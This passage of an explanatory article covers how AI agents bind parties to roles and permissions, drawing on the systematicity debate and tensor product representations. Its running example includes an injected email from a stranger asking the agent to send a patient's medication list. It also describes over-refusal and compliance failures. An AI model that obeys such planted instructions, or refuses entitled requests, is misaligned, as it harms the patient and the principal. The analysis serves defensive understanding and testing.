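# Role binding in AI models: tracking whose goals and permissions are whose

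## Why an assistant must keep track of several parties

Role binding is the ability to represent which party fills which role in a situation. A *role* is a position in a relation, such as buyer, patient or employer, and a *filler* is the person or thing that occupies it. The word "binding" comes from the study of perception, where researchers ask how a brain that registers red, blue, square and circle keeps track of which colour goes with which shape. A similar problem arises in language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which have to keep track of which goals and permissions belong to which person. This became a practical problem once companies began to sell language models as *agents*, which send messages, make calls and commit money on someone's behalf.

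Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, list several products that talk to other people on a user's behalf. Pine AI, where Li works, disputes bills by phone for its customers, and Google's "Ask for Me" calls small businesses to ask about prices and availability. In an ordinary chat, the person typing also gives the instructions and receives the benefit, so a model that didn't distinguish these roles would do little harm. Li and Shi argue that "help whoever you are talking to" becomes the wrong rule once the agent talks to other people.

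### Maya, Leo, Omar and an email

Suppose Maya asks an assistant to arrange care for her father, Leo, who is coming home after a hip operation. She wants a nurse to visit twice a week. She hopes to pay 95 dollars a visit and would go up to 120 if necessary, but she doesn't want the clinic to know her limit. Leo prefers afternoons. The assistant writes to Omar, who keeps the clinic's schedule. Omar's asking price is 135 dollars a visit, and he would like to fill some empty mornings. While the assistant waits for his answer, it searches Maya's inbox for the discharge papers and finds an email from a stranger who signs as a "care coordinator" and wants Leo's medication list by noon.

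Maya is the *principal*, the party on whose behalf and by whose authority the agent acts. Leo is the *beneficiary*, the party whose interests the task should serve. Omar is the *counterparty*, someone the agent deals with who is not its principal and may want something different. A *source* is the party or channel a piece of text came from. Maya and Omar are also the sources of their own messages, but the stranger is only a source and has no authority.

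The assistant can still treat Omar well and make use of the email. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation without representing that side's interests. It should also treat instructions in an email that a user shares as information. An assistant following this approach could tell Maya that somebody wants the medication list, but it would not send the list on the basis of the email alone.

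Exchange any two of the four people and the errand goes wrong in its own way.

| People exchanged | What the assistant then does |
|---|---|
| Maya and Leo | Takes Leo's grumble that he needs no nurse as an order to stop looking, and picks visiting hours to suit Maya's diary |
| Maya and Omar | Reports the 120-dollar limit to Omar as if to an employer, and bargains with Maya |
| Leo and Omar | Books mornings because the clinic needs them filled, and treats Leo's wish for afternoons as an opening bid |
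| Maya and the stranger | Sends the medication list, and notes Maya's own instructions without acting on them |
| Leo and the stranger | Arranges whatever would help the "care coordinator", and sets Leo's preferences aside as unverified text |
| Omar and the stranger | Negotiates with someone who has no nurses to offer, and ignores the clinic's real quote |

A *swap error* gives one party the role, goal or permission that belongs to another party in the same context. The error can be smaller than the one in the table, with only a single preference or permission assigned to the wrong party. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that developers had organised around one user and that came to involve other people. The reported problems included assistants in households, care settings and shared cars that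 attached one person's conversation history to another person. The review counts 118 distinct risks, 94 of them with empirical support from the study that reported them.

Confusing Maya with Leo is the easiest mistake to overlook, because common definitions leave little room for the distinction between them. Chen and colleagues use "principal" for a user whose objectives, instructions, authority or resources the assistant should represent or act upon. Here the instructions and money are Maya's, but the objective is Leo's recovery. Li and Shi work with a principal, an agent and a counterparty, so Leo would appear only as a third party whose confidences the agent should keep. Anthropic comes closer by separating the people whose instructions count from those whose interests count. But the second group is broad enough to include Omar, while the beneficiary is the particular person the task is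 for.

Merging the two roles causes harm whichever way the assistant does it. If it treats Leo as the principal because the care is for him, he can cancel the care in a moment of irritation, and anyone who claims to speak for him, as the "care coordinator" roughly does, can give the assistant orders. If it treats Maya as the beneficiary because she gives the orders, it will measure success by her convenience and her bank balance, and may count cheap morning visits that Leo sleeps through as a success.

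Maya's authority also has limits. She can commit her own money, but to release her father's medical records she needs his consent or some legal power to act for him. Leo may therefore be able to veto that release without directing the agent in anything else.

### What a list of people and permissions leaves open

Binding means representing which person or thing has which role or attribute, not merely that both are present. A model might register that a conversation includes Maya, Leo, Omar and a stranger, and that there is a principal, a beneficiary and a counterparty, without representing who holds which role. Even if nobody holds two roles, there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways to fill them, and only one is right.

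The gap is larger for permissions. Suppose there are four people and three permissions: setting the price limit, seeing the medication list and changing the visiting hours. Several people may share a permission, so each permission could belong to any of the 15 non-empty groups of people. That gives 15³ = 3,375 possible arrangements, all of which include the same people and the same permissions.

A model can often get by on the lists alone. If only one person in the conversation seems likely to own a credit card, guessing who may approve a payment will usually work. The way to expose the guess is to keep the words and change the arrangement. "Maya may see the list and Omar may not" has the same words as "Omar may see the list and Maya may not", and a model that treats the two alike has not bound the permission to anybody. (Whoever can represent one of these can presumably represent the other,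 a property known as systematicity, and whether neural networks must have it is an old dispute.)

In practice, an agent must maintain several bindings at once. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe the job as tracking who is speaking, what each user wants and which constraints govern each request. They expect attribution errors to become more likely with more users and longer contexts.

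### Three failures that can look the same

Suppose the assistant does send Leo's medication list to the stranger, although Maya had said that only the clinic may have it.

The model may have made a *tracking failure*, where it assigns a role to the wrong party, in this case by treating the request for the list as Maya's. Or it may have made a *ranking failure*, where it correctly attributes the request to an outsider and the restriction to Maya but misjudges whose instruction takes priority, perhaps because a care coordinator sounds official. In a *compliance failure*, the model gets both the parties and the ranking right but doesn't act accordingly. Training that rewarded finished tasks could produce this, if sending the list looked like a way to finish.

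A ranking failure breaks some rule about whose instructions take priority, and AI developers publish their rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" that gives every instruction an authority level, to resolve conflicts among instructions from OpenAI, developers who build on its models, and users. OpenAI announced a revised Model Spec on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. However, the new list of risks separates manipulation by third parties from harmful instructions by users or developers. This is the right distinction for Maya's case, because an assistant that confuses the two might respond to the stranger's email by becoming suspicious of Maya.

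Anthropic ranks itself first, then operators (the businesses that deploy Claude), then users. It adds that this is not a strict hierarchy, because users have some entitlements that operators cannot override. Given such exceptions, some cases where a model seems to rank the parties wrongly will turn out to be disagreements about the rule.

The medication list reaches the stranger in all three cases, so the output alone does not reveal the cause. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, make a related point about experiments that moved an instruction from one channel of a model's input to another and often found the output unchanged. The model may have misperceived where the instruction came from, or perceived it correctly and ignored the hierarchy. (The second possibility covers both ranking and compliance failures.)

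Careful tests can help narrow down why a model fails. In one test, Yang and colleagues give a model conflicting requests, for instance from a chief executive and an engineer, and have it list which it accepts and which it refuses. They check separately whether it carries out the accepted ones. A correct list with bad execution suggests that the model failed to comply or was unable to do the work. A wrong list is harder to interpret, because the model may have attributed the executive's order to the engineer or ranked the engineer higher. One could then ask the model who wrote each request, but a correct answer would show only that the information was available when asked for, not that the model used it to decide.

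The same uncertainty affects overly cautious mistakes. If Maya asks for her copy of the visiting schedule and the assistant declines, that is *over-refusal*, declining a request that the requester was entitled to make. The assistant may have mistaken her for an outsider, or recognised her but given too much weight to a general rule about privacy. Li and Shi include such requests in their tests, for example a principal asking for a summary of her own notes, because otherwise an agent that refused everybody would look perfectly discreet. The right fix depends on the cause, since clearer labels on incoming text might correct a tracking failure but will do little for a model that has the labels right and disregards them.

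### One stream of text

A human assistant would hear Maya's voice on the phone and see Omar's address at the top of a letter, but a language model receives all its text as a single sequence of *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The sequence that Ye and colleagues describe contains the standing instructions, the user's requests, the earlier dialogue, any retrieved documents and the model's own reasoning.

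*Role tags* are markers in the model's input that label a stretch of text as system (the standing instructions), user, assistant (the model's replies), reasoning or tool output (results from a search, a mailbox or another program). The labels also indicate rank. System text outranks user text, and the model should treat tool output as information rather than as instructions.

In Maya's errand, her request appears under the user tag. Omar's replies and the stranger's email arrive as tool output, because the assistant fetched them from a mailbox. Leo has no tag and is only mentioned in what other people write. If Maya pastes the stranger's email into her message, the stranger's words also appear under the user tag. Leo's words do too if he borrows her tablet and types a question.

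A role tag marks a channel, and several parties can share one. The interfaces that Yang and colleagues evaluated had no separate tags for different users, so the experimenters put every user's text under a single user tag and marked in the text who had written what. Even a model that read every tag perfectly would have to work out from the text who the parties are.

### Looking inside the model

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers often thousands of entries long. The vectors pass through a stack of *layers*, each of which adjusts them. *Activations*, or hidden states, are the values these vectors take along the way. Early in the stack, the activation at the word "list" may reflect little more than the word. Further up, it can also reflect that the list is Leo's and that an outsider wants it. The model uses the last activation in the sequence to compute a probability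 for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats the process.

*Attention* is the part of a layer that carries information from one position to another. At each position $t$ the model computes a query vector $q_t$, a key vector $k_t$ and a value vector $v_t$. The query at $t$ is compared with the key at every position $s$ up to and including $t$, which gives the weights

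$$a_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. Position $t$ then receives the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_s a_{ts} v_s$. Roughly, the query stands for what the position needs and the keys for what the other positions have to offer.

When the assistant is about to name a price to Omar, attention should retrieve Maya's 95, not her private 120 or Omar's 135. All three are prices for the same visit. The attention formula doesn't mark a number as Maya's or as secret, so earlier layers must have encoded that in the keys and values, or the query must pick out the right number in some other way. If neither happens, attention can retrieve the wrong one.

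Researchers look for such information with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a property off the activations. A linear probe multiplies an activation by learned weights and returns a probability for each class, for example each role tag. A probe trained on ordinary conversations could score well on style alone, because text under the user tag tends to consist of questions and text under the reasoning tag sounds like analysis. Ye and colleagues avoided this by taking web text that was not written as instructions and wrapping the same passages in each of five role tags, so that only the tag varied. They trained a probe at every layer, using 1,250 sequences per model.

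A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers use *interventions*, in which they change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. For example, they might prepare two conversations that differ only in whether Maya lets the clinic see the medication list, then copy the activations at one layer and position from the conversation where she allows it into the one where she doesn't. If the assistant now offers Omar the list, the copied activations carried something that affects how the model handles the permission. Another kind of intervention, steering, adds a chosen vector to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour.

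Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, used probes and steering to study how a model handles conflicting instructions. The probes picked up signals of conflict and decision at an early stage. Tracing contributions to the model's output showed that it detected conflicts between system and user instructions more strongly than conflicts involving social cues such as authority or consensus, yet it consistently resolved only the social conflicts. Detecting a conflict and resolving it therefore seem to be separable, which gives some support for treating tracking separately from what comes after it.

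Zeng's steering vectors increased instruction following regardless of the role the instruction came from. A vector like that might make Maya's assistant more likely to follow her restriction on the medication list, but also more likely to do what the stranger's email asks. An experimenter who checked only the first effect would think the assistant had become better at ranking Maya's instructions above the stranger's.

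## The argument that neural networks need not be systematic

Anyone who understands "Maya may see Omar's file" also understands "Omar may see Maya's file". This connection is an example of systematicity. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that human thought has this property and that nothing in the design of a neural network requires it. If the same is true of the networks inside today's assistants, we can't assume that an assistant that respects a permission in one direction will also respect it in the other.

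### The argument of 1988

The philosopher Fodor and the cognitive scientist Pylyshyn criticised *connectionism*, the programme of modelling the mind as a network of simple units that pass activation to one another along weighted links. They defended the *classical* view that thinking consists of operations on structured symbols, as in logic or a computer program.

1. Human thought is systematic. Nobody can think that John loves Mary and yet be unable to think that Mary loves John.
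2. So regular a pattern is no accident, and a theory of the mind should explain it.
3. Structured symbols explain it. If the thought that John loves Mary consists of symbols for John, loving and Mary in a certain arrangement, anyone who can form it already has all the parts of the other thought.
4. The design of a network does not explain it, because a network could represent either thought without being able to represent the other.
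5. So the mind, at the level of thoughts, is a system of structured symbols, even if a network is what runs it.

Fodor and Pylyshyn support premise 1 by comparing fluent speakers with someone who has memorised a phrase book. The memoriser might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's. Native speakers don't have such gaps. (They do have gaps in vocabulary, since one can learn "cat" without learning "conifer", but systematicity only connects thoughts made of the same parts.) A mind with gaps like the memoriser's would be *punctate*, meaning that its abilities would be unconnected. Fodor and Pylyshyn were willing to bet that even animals are not like this. A punctate animal might learn to pick the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle, but could never be trained to pick the one in which the triangle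 is larger.

For premise 3, *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) writes "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" as $I(a,b,c)$. A system that builds this formula by putting three names into three places can also build $I(b,a,c)$ and the other four orders. It can replace $a$ with a variable to get $\exists x\, I(x,b,c)$, "someone introduced Bill to Claire", and it can do the same with $b$ or $c$.

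One might try to escape premise 4 by giving the network a separate unit for each person in each role. Fodor and Pylyshyn's answer to this can be adapted to permissions. Suppose Maya may see Leo's medical file and Omar may change the visiting schedule. The active units would be Maya-as-holder, Omar-as-holder, seeing, changing, file-as-object and schedule-as-object. The same units would be active if Omar could see the file and Maya could change the schedule, so the network could not distinguish the right arrangement from a swap error. Units for whole combinations, such as Maya-as-someone-who-may-see-the-file, would remove the ambiguity, but their number would grow towards the number of sentences in the language. They would also be independent, so a network could have the unit for Maya seeing Omar's file but lack the one for Omar seeing Maya's.

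Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network can behave systematically, since it can implement any computer program, including one that manipulates structured symbols. They objected that a network's architecture doesn't explain why it behaves systematically. Fodor and McLaughlin sharpened this objection in a later paper, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They argued that training can produce a network that recognises both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", but can also produce one that recognises only the first, so systematicity in a network is a lucky accident. For an assistant, the argument shows that gaps in systematicity are possible, but not how common they are.

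### A language of four sentences

Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate the difference between having systematicity and explaining it with a tiny language. It has two names, *a* and *b*, one relation, *R*, and exactly four sentences: *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A lookup table with four entries covers the whole language, so a mind that used it would never make a mistake. But if every mind in some population had all four sentences, the table wouldn't explain why, because a lookup table can also have only three entries.

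Aizawa (2020), in *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments*, illustrates this by giving each of the four thoughts about John and Mary its own playing-card symbol. If ♥ means that John loves Mary and ♣ means that Mary loves John, a thinker could lose ♥ and keep ♣. A thinker who builds both thoughts from parts could not lose just one in this way, because losing the concept of Mary would remove both.

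Goodale and Mascarenhas grant that the table is probably the most efficient design for a language this small. But it scales badly. With $n$ names there are $n^2$ sentences of this form, so 100 names require 10,000 entries, while a structured system needs 100 names, one relation and a rule for combining them. An assistant that served only Maya and Omar could use a table. Four correct answers would be consistent with either design, so to tell them apart we could add a third person to the conversation.

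### Replies to the argument

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, one of the main connectionists in the dispute, agreed that symbolic systems are systematic automatically and that making a network systematic takes ingenuity. He proposed that a vector can have constituents if it is built from role vectors and filler vectors by an operation called the tensor product. Such a vector doesn't contain its parts the way a written sentence contains its words, but the network can recover them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Chalmers showed in 1990 that a network can process a complex representation correctly even without extracting its parts. This is a good reply to the claim that systematicity requires literal symbols. It is less help with premise 4, because a designer who builds role and filler vectors into a network has added the structure that the bare design lacked.

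Smolensky also allowed constituents to vary with context, so that "coffee" contributes something different to "can with coffee" and "man with coffee". Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that this leaves inference unexplained. Turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris, but this follows only if "slower than" means the same thing each time. Similarly, a network in which the meaning of "may see" shifts a little with the person who holds the permission might draw most conclusions correctly but draw wrong ones about a few people.

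Aizawa attacked premise 3 instead, arguing that structured symbols don't guarantee systematicity either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) describes his counterexample, a machine that builds sentences from words such as "John", "Mary", "Jane" and "loves". Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane" but blocks all three reversals. Ordinary software can have the same gap. If an access form has a "viewer" menu that lists only staff and an "owner" menu that lists only patients, it can record that Omar may see Leo's file but not that Leo may see Omar's.

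Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that symbol systems can have such gaps, but point out that somebody has to add a restriction to create them. Systematicity is the default, and they think this explains it. Aizawa holds theories to a higher standard, which Phillips (2007) illustrates with astronomy in *Kenneth Aizawa, The Systematicity Arguments, Studies in Brain and Mind*. Planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre could reproduce this by adding circles to the planets' paths, but it follows without any addition if the planets orbit the Sun. By that standard, a classical theory that has to add "and every name may go in every place" has not explained systematicity.

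The dispute is about how much it matters that an architecture is systematic by default. For an assistant, such a default is useful but not a guarantee. Connecting a language model to a structured permissions database doesn't ensure that every permission has a counterpart in the other direction, but an engineer can read the database's rules and see the gap. In a network, she would have to find it by testing or by studying the activations.

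Other critics doubt that people are as systematic as premise 1 requires. Even Fodor and Pylyshyn were unsure how systematic natural languages are, and Aizawa recasts their challenge as explaining why thought is as systematic as it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Kent Johnson thinks that careful definitions of systematicity turn out either trivial or false. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people use rules of thumb rather than strict rules, and let their knowledge of the world distort their judgements of whether an argument is valid. These are strong replies if the aim is a theory of the human mind, because a network that makes human mistakes may be a better model of people than a flawless symbol system. They help less in Leo's case, because the possibility that a tired receptionist would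 also have mixed up the names does not make his medical file any safer.

### A network that learned to learn

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) said they had met the challenge. They trained a standard transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on miniature languages in which some words stand for coloured discs and others for operations. If "fep" means a red disc and "blicket" means "three times", then "fep blicket" means three red discs. Each input contained a few translated examples from one language and one untranslated string, which the network had to translate. The words changed their meanings from one language to the next, so the network could not memorise a dictionary and had to work from the examples. This kind of training is called *meta-learning*, or learning to learn.

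In the test, one colour word appeared in the examples only by itself, but the network had to combine it with the operations. An assistant faces a similar demand when one message introduces a new person and the next gives that person a permission. Lake and Baroni concluded that networks can reach human-like systematicity if they are trained to combine known parts in new ways.

Goodale and Mascarenhas reran the version of the network that had generalised best, which its makers had reported as perfectly systematic. They found failures at three levels.

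Level-one failures occur within a single language. Goodale and Mascarenhas generated 100 random strings and tried each with every pairing of words and colours. The network translated 51 strings correctly under all the pairings, 24 under only some and 25 under none. One of the difficult strings had the form "red surround blue after blue thrice", where blue is the colour the examples showed only by itself. "Red surround blue" means red, blue, red, and "blue thrice" means three blues. The part following "after" comes first in the output, so the correct answer is blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red. The network answered correctly for 46 percent of the pairings, or 70 percent counting answers based on an unintended way of grouping the words. Shuffling the examples raised these figures to 64 and 86 percent, although the order of the examples should make no difference.

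In the same languages, the network succeeded on "blue surround blue after blue thrice". Goodale and Mascarenhas liken this to a person who understands one sentence about Ann, Bill and Claire but not another. This comparison may overstate the network's ability. The correct output is six blue discs, and a network that mixed up which blue goes where would still produce it, so succeeding on this string is no evidence of binding.

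Level-two failures depend on which words go with which colours, though this should make no difference. On the red-and-blue string, accuracy was 16 percent when yellow was the colour seen only by itself and 62 percent when green was. A comparable failure in an assistant would be a privacy rule that works for some names and not for others.

Level-three failures concern the rules. In training, every operation had produced between two and eight discs. The network could learn to repeat a disc two to eight times, though less reliably towards the upper end, but it could not learn to repeat it once or nine times. It failed at these lengths even when the answer was among the examples and it only had to copy it. Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained a new network without any operation of length four, and it could not reliably generalize to that length.

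Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, question how new the original test problems were. Ignoring labels, 179 of the 200 validation languages combined operations in the same way as at least one of the 100,000 training languages. Woydt and colleagues also ran a version of the network ten times on every test question. In the three worst languages, it answered 41, 52 and 54 percent correctly. Some errors were consistent, such as reading the word for "twice" as "thrice", while others occurred intermittently with no visible pattern. They consider erratic errors worse, because nobody can tell which assumption to correct. For example, if an assistant always assumed that spouses may read each other's files, its developer could find and fix the error, but it would be much harder to repair an assistant that released files for a few unpredictable combinations of names.

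These results refute the claim that the 2023 network was perfectly systematic. But they are weak evidence about current assistants, since the network had a vocabulary of only eight invented words and six colours and was never trained on ordinary text. Goodale and Mascarenhas mention that GPT-4 scored 58 percent on the task, but that figure comes from Lake and Baroni's supplement and describes a model that OpenAI has long since replaced. Their closing statement that current networks of generic design don't behave systematically therefore goes beyond their experiments. They also object that good behaviour would not by itself explain systematicity, and that objection doesn't depend on the scores.

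Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, take a more favourable view, based on large language models. These models can write a proof in Shakespearean verse that there are infinitely many primes, though such a proof is unlikely to have been in their training data, and they are increasingly fluent in programming languages. In conversation they don't seem to have the piecemeal minds that worried Fodor and Pylyshyn. Griffiths and colleagues still see a gap between networks and people, but consider it smaller than ever. They note that a change in capital letters, spelling or tone can still lead a model to respond unsafely to a dangerous request, and that models which handle images can still attach a property to the wrong object.

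The two assessments are compatible because they use different standards. Griffiths and colleagues compare networks with people, who also fall short of strict rules, whereas Goodale and Mascarenhas look for any failure that a rule-following system would not make. Maya has reason to care about both, because an assistant could be as systematic as a good secretary on ordinary messages and still have gaps. A stranger who can send it thousands of differently worded emails is more likely to find those gaps than someone who has to telephone a secretary.

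### Systematic behaviour and systematic representation

Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, argue that much of the research conflates two properties. A model is *behaviourally* systematic if it gives the right outputs for related inputs, such as a sentence and its reversal. It is *representationally* systematic if its internal states for those inputs share parts and its processing is sensitive to how the parts are combined. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about representations, but most later tests measure behaviour.

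Systematic behavior and systematic representations can each occur without the other, at least over a limited range of cases. Vegner and colleagues describe an experiment in which a transformer learned from taxi journeys in Manhattan to predict the next turn. It predicted very well, yet its implicit map contained roads that don't exist, and its routes often failed when the experimenters forced a detour. In another experiment, researchers could read the variables underlying a task from a transformer's activations, but the network didn't use them on problems unlike those in its training, and it failed on those problems. Vegner and colleagues find the evidence for systematic representations in transformers mixed, although interpretability researchers have found some symbol-like structure in language models.

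Safe delegation needs systematic behaviour. Leo suffers if the wrong person receives his medication list, whatever the model's internal vectors look like. A lookup table that covered every case would protect him, but nobody can test every case. Four people and three permissions already allow thousands of arrangements, even before the names or wording vary. Trust in an untested arrangement therefore has to rest partly on knowledge of how the model works. If the model stores the holder of a permission separately from the permission, and demonstrably uses both when it acts, there is some reason to expect it to handle a new name as it handled earlier ones.

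A network that became systematic by accident during training would serve Maya as well as one whose design guaranteed it, provided that somebody checked that network and checked it again after retraining. Delegation therefore does not need the explanation Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded of why systems of a certain design *must* be systematic.

### Exchanging the names

The 1988 argument suggests a simple check. A tester gives the assistant the rule "Maya may see Omar's file, but not the reverse" and has Maya and Omar each ask for the other's file. The tester then swaps the names in the rule and repeats both requests. A model that follows the rule should do equally well both times.

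Equal scores are not enough, however, because a model that refuses everyone gets half the answers right in each version. The table shows how several ways of deciding would score on the four requests.

| How the model decides | Original rule: Maya asks, Omar asks | Names exchanged: Maya asks, Omar asks | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | yes, no | no, yes | 4 of 4 |
| Favours Maya whatever the rule | yes, no | yes, no | 2 of 4 |
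| Refuses everybody | no, no | no, no | 2 of 4 |
| Allows anyone the rule mentions | yes, yes | yes, yes | 2 of 4 |
| Allows whoever the rule names first | yes, no | no, yes | 4 of 4 |

A model that favours Maya scores perfectly until the names are swapped. The last row is more troubling, because a model can get a perfect score by granting access to whoever is named first. Rewording the rule as "Omar's file is open to Maya, but not the reverse" exposes this shortcut, since the person named first must now be refused. Vegner and colleagues make the general point that a test is valid only if passing it requires the intended ability. They cite animals that seemed to understand "same" and "different" but were responding to how varied a set of items was.

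There are two ways to exchange the names, and they test different things. One is to exchange them everywhere in the conversation, so that the scheduler is now Maya and the daughter is Omar. If $x$ is the whole text, $\sigma$ the exchange and $f(x)$ the set of people the model allows to see the other's file, then a systematic model satisfies

$$f(\sigma(x)) = \sigma(f(x)).$$

Exchanging two names everywhere changes only the labels, so any difference in accuracy means that the model is sensitive to the names themselves, as Lake and Baroni's network was to yellow and green. Exchanging the names only in the rule leaves everyone's job and history the same, but the rule may then conflict with what seems plausible, for example that a scheduler has more reason to read a client's file than the client has to read the scheduler's. Errors are more likely in this second case because world knowledge interferes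 with logical judgement in both people and language models.

Passing the test shows that, for the names and wordings tested, the model's behaviour depended on the arrangement and not only on which people were mentioned. It doesn't show systematic representation, since a lookup table or a subtler shortcut could give the same answers. Testing more names and wordings makes these explanations less likely. If 300 independent trials produce no errors, we can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent, but only for cases drawn from the same pool. Goodale and Mascarenhas found that their network was flawless on 51 strings and always failed on 25 others, so a test drawn only from the 51 would have missed those failures.

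A stricter version of the test uses a name in a role it has never occupied before. The philosopher Robert Hadley calls success at this *strong* systematicity, as opposed to the *weak* kind, in which each word has already appeared in the same position in some other training sentence. Vegner and colleagues doubt that anyone can establish strong systematicity in a large language model without access to its training data. Using an invented name partly addresses this problem. To learn about the representation itself, a researcher could swap the model's internal activations for Maya and Omar, leave the text unchanged, and see whether the model now assigns each person's permissions to the other.

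A model that fails the test is not behaviourally systematic for this kind of rule, which is reason enough to put a check outside the model before it releases any files. But the model may still have the right representation and not use it, or something incidental may get in the way. Vegner and colleagues describe a benchmark that required models to turn sentences into logical formulas. When other researchers changed the notation without changing what the formulas meant, the same models did much better on new sentence structures.

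A single error also can't distinguish a tracking failure from a compliance failure, but the pattern of errors gives a clue. If the model opens Maya's file for Omar because it has swapped the two people, it should also refuse Maya when she asks for Omar's file, whereas a model that tends to complete requests will grant both.

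## How a vector can record who fills which role, and how it goes wrong

If a model knows that Maya is the principal and Omar the counterparty, some of its activations must be different from what they would be if the two exchanged roles. The simplest way to put several pieces of information into one vector is to add them, but a sum has no such difference. Write $f_M$ and $f_O$ for vectors that stand for Maya and Omar, and $r_P$ and $r_C$ for vectors that stand for principal and counterparty. Then

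$$(f_M + r_P) + (f_O + r_C) = (f_O + r_P) + (f_M + r_C).$$

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues point out in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) that "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" also get the same vector if a network only adds the vectors for the words. The sum records which people and roles are present, but not who has which role.

Using a separate vector for each combination, such as Maya-as-principal, would remove the ambiguity, but it would have the same drawbacks that Fodor and Pylyshyn found in using a separate unit for each combination.

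### Tensor products

The solution in Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) is to multiply each filler by its role before adding anything. The *tensor product* $f \otimes r$ is the table of all products of an entry of $f$ with an entry of $r$. A whole situation is the sum of these tables,

$$T = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i.$$

For a small example, let Maya be $(1, 0)$, Omar $(0, 1)$, principal $(1, 0)$ and counterparty $(0.6, 0.8)$. Both role vectors have length 1, and their overlap, or dot product, is 0.6. Some overlap is plausible, since a principal and a counterparty are both parties to a negotiation. With rows for the people,

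$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If Maya and Omar exchange roles, the two rows of $T$ swap, so $T$ changes. The plain sum of the four vectors stays $(2.6, 1.8)$.

To find out who has a given role, the network needs an operation called *unbinding*. For each role $j$ it uses a vector $u_j$ such that $r_i \cdot u_j = 1$ if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. Multiplying $T$ by this vector removes every filler except the right one:

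$$T u_j = \sum_i f_i \,(r_i \cdot u_j) = f_j.$$

Such vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. For the principal, $u = (1, -0.75)$ works, because its dot product is 1 with $(1, 0)$ and $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$ with $(0.6, 0.8)$. Multiplying $T$ by $u$ gives $(1, 0)$, which is Maya's vector alone.

A network could also take a shortcut and multiply $T$ by the principal vector itself. This gives $(1, 0.6)$, which is Maya at full strength plus Omar at 0.6. Smolensky calls the unwanted part an intrusion and proves that, for role vectors of equal length, its size is the cosine of the angle between the two roles. The shortcut is exact only if the roles are at right angles.

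Zhang and McCoy (2026) show in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that if activations have tensor product structure, a linear probe for a role does the same job as an unbinding vector. A probe that identifies the principal would in effect unbind the principal role and compare the result with the vector for each person.

The same operation can also find a person's role, but the answer may be less clear because one person often has several roles, while a role such as principal usually has only one filler. If Maya is both the principal and the payer, looking up her role returns the sum of the two role vectors.

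### The cost of similar roles

The unbinding vector in the example has length 1.25, although both role vectors have length 1. For two unit role vectors with overlap $c$, the vector that reads the principal must be at right angles to the counterparty, so it can use only the part of $r_P$ that the two roles don't share:

$$u_P = \frac{r_P - c\, r_C}{1 - c^2}, \qquad \|u_P\| = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - c^2}}.$$

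As the roles become more alike, the unshared part shrinks and the network has to scale it up more. Any random noise in $T$ grows by the same factor, which is 1.25 at an overlap of 0.6 and about 3.2 at 0.95.

Suppose every entry of $T$ has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. An assistant reads the principal role and picks Maya or Omar, whichever scores higher. It picks Omar with the following probabilities.

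| Overlap between the roles | Reading with the role vector | Reading with the unbinding vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 0.6 | 17% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 45% | 23% |

Exact unbinding is better than the shortcut despite the extra noise, but it still fails when the roles are nearly identical. At an overlap of 1, the unbinding vector doesn't exist, and $T$ becomes $(f_M + f_O) \otimes r$, which again records only who is present. This is the "bag-of-words" scheme in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* by McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), where every item has the same role.

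### How much a tensor product can hold

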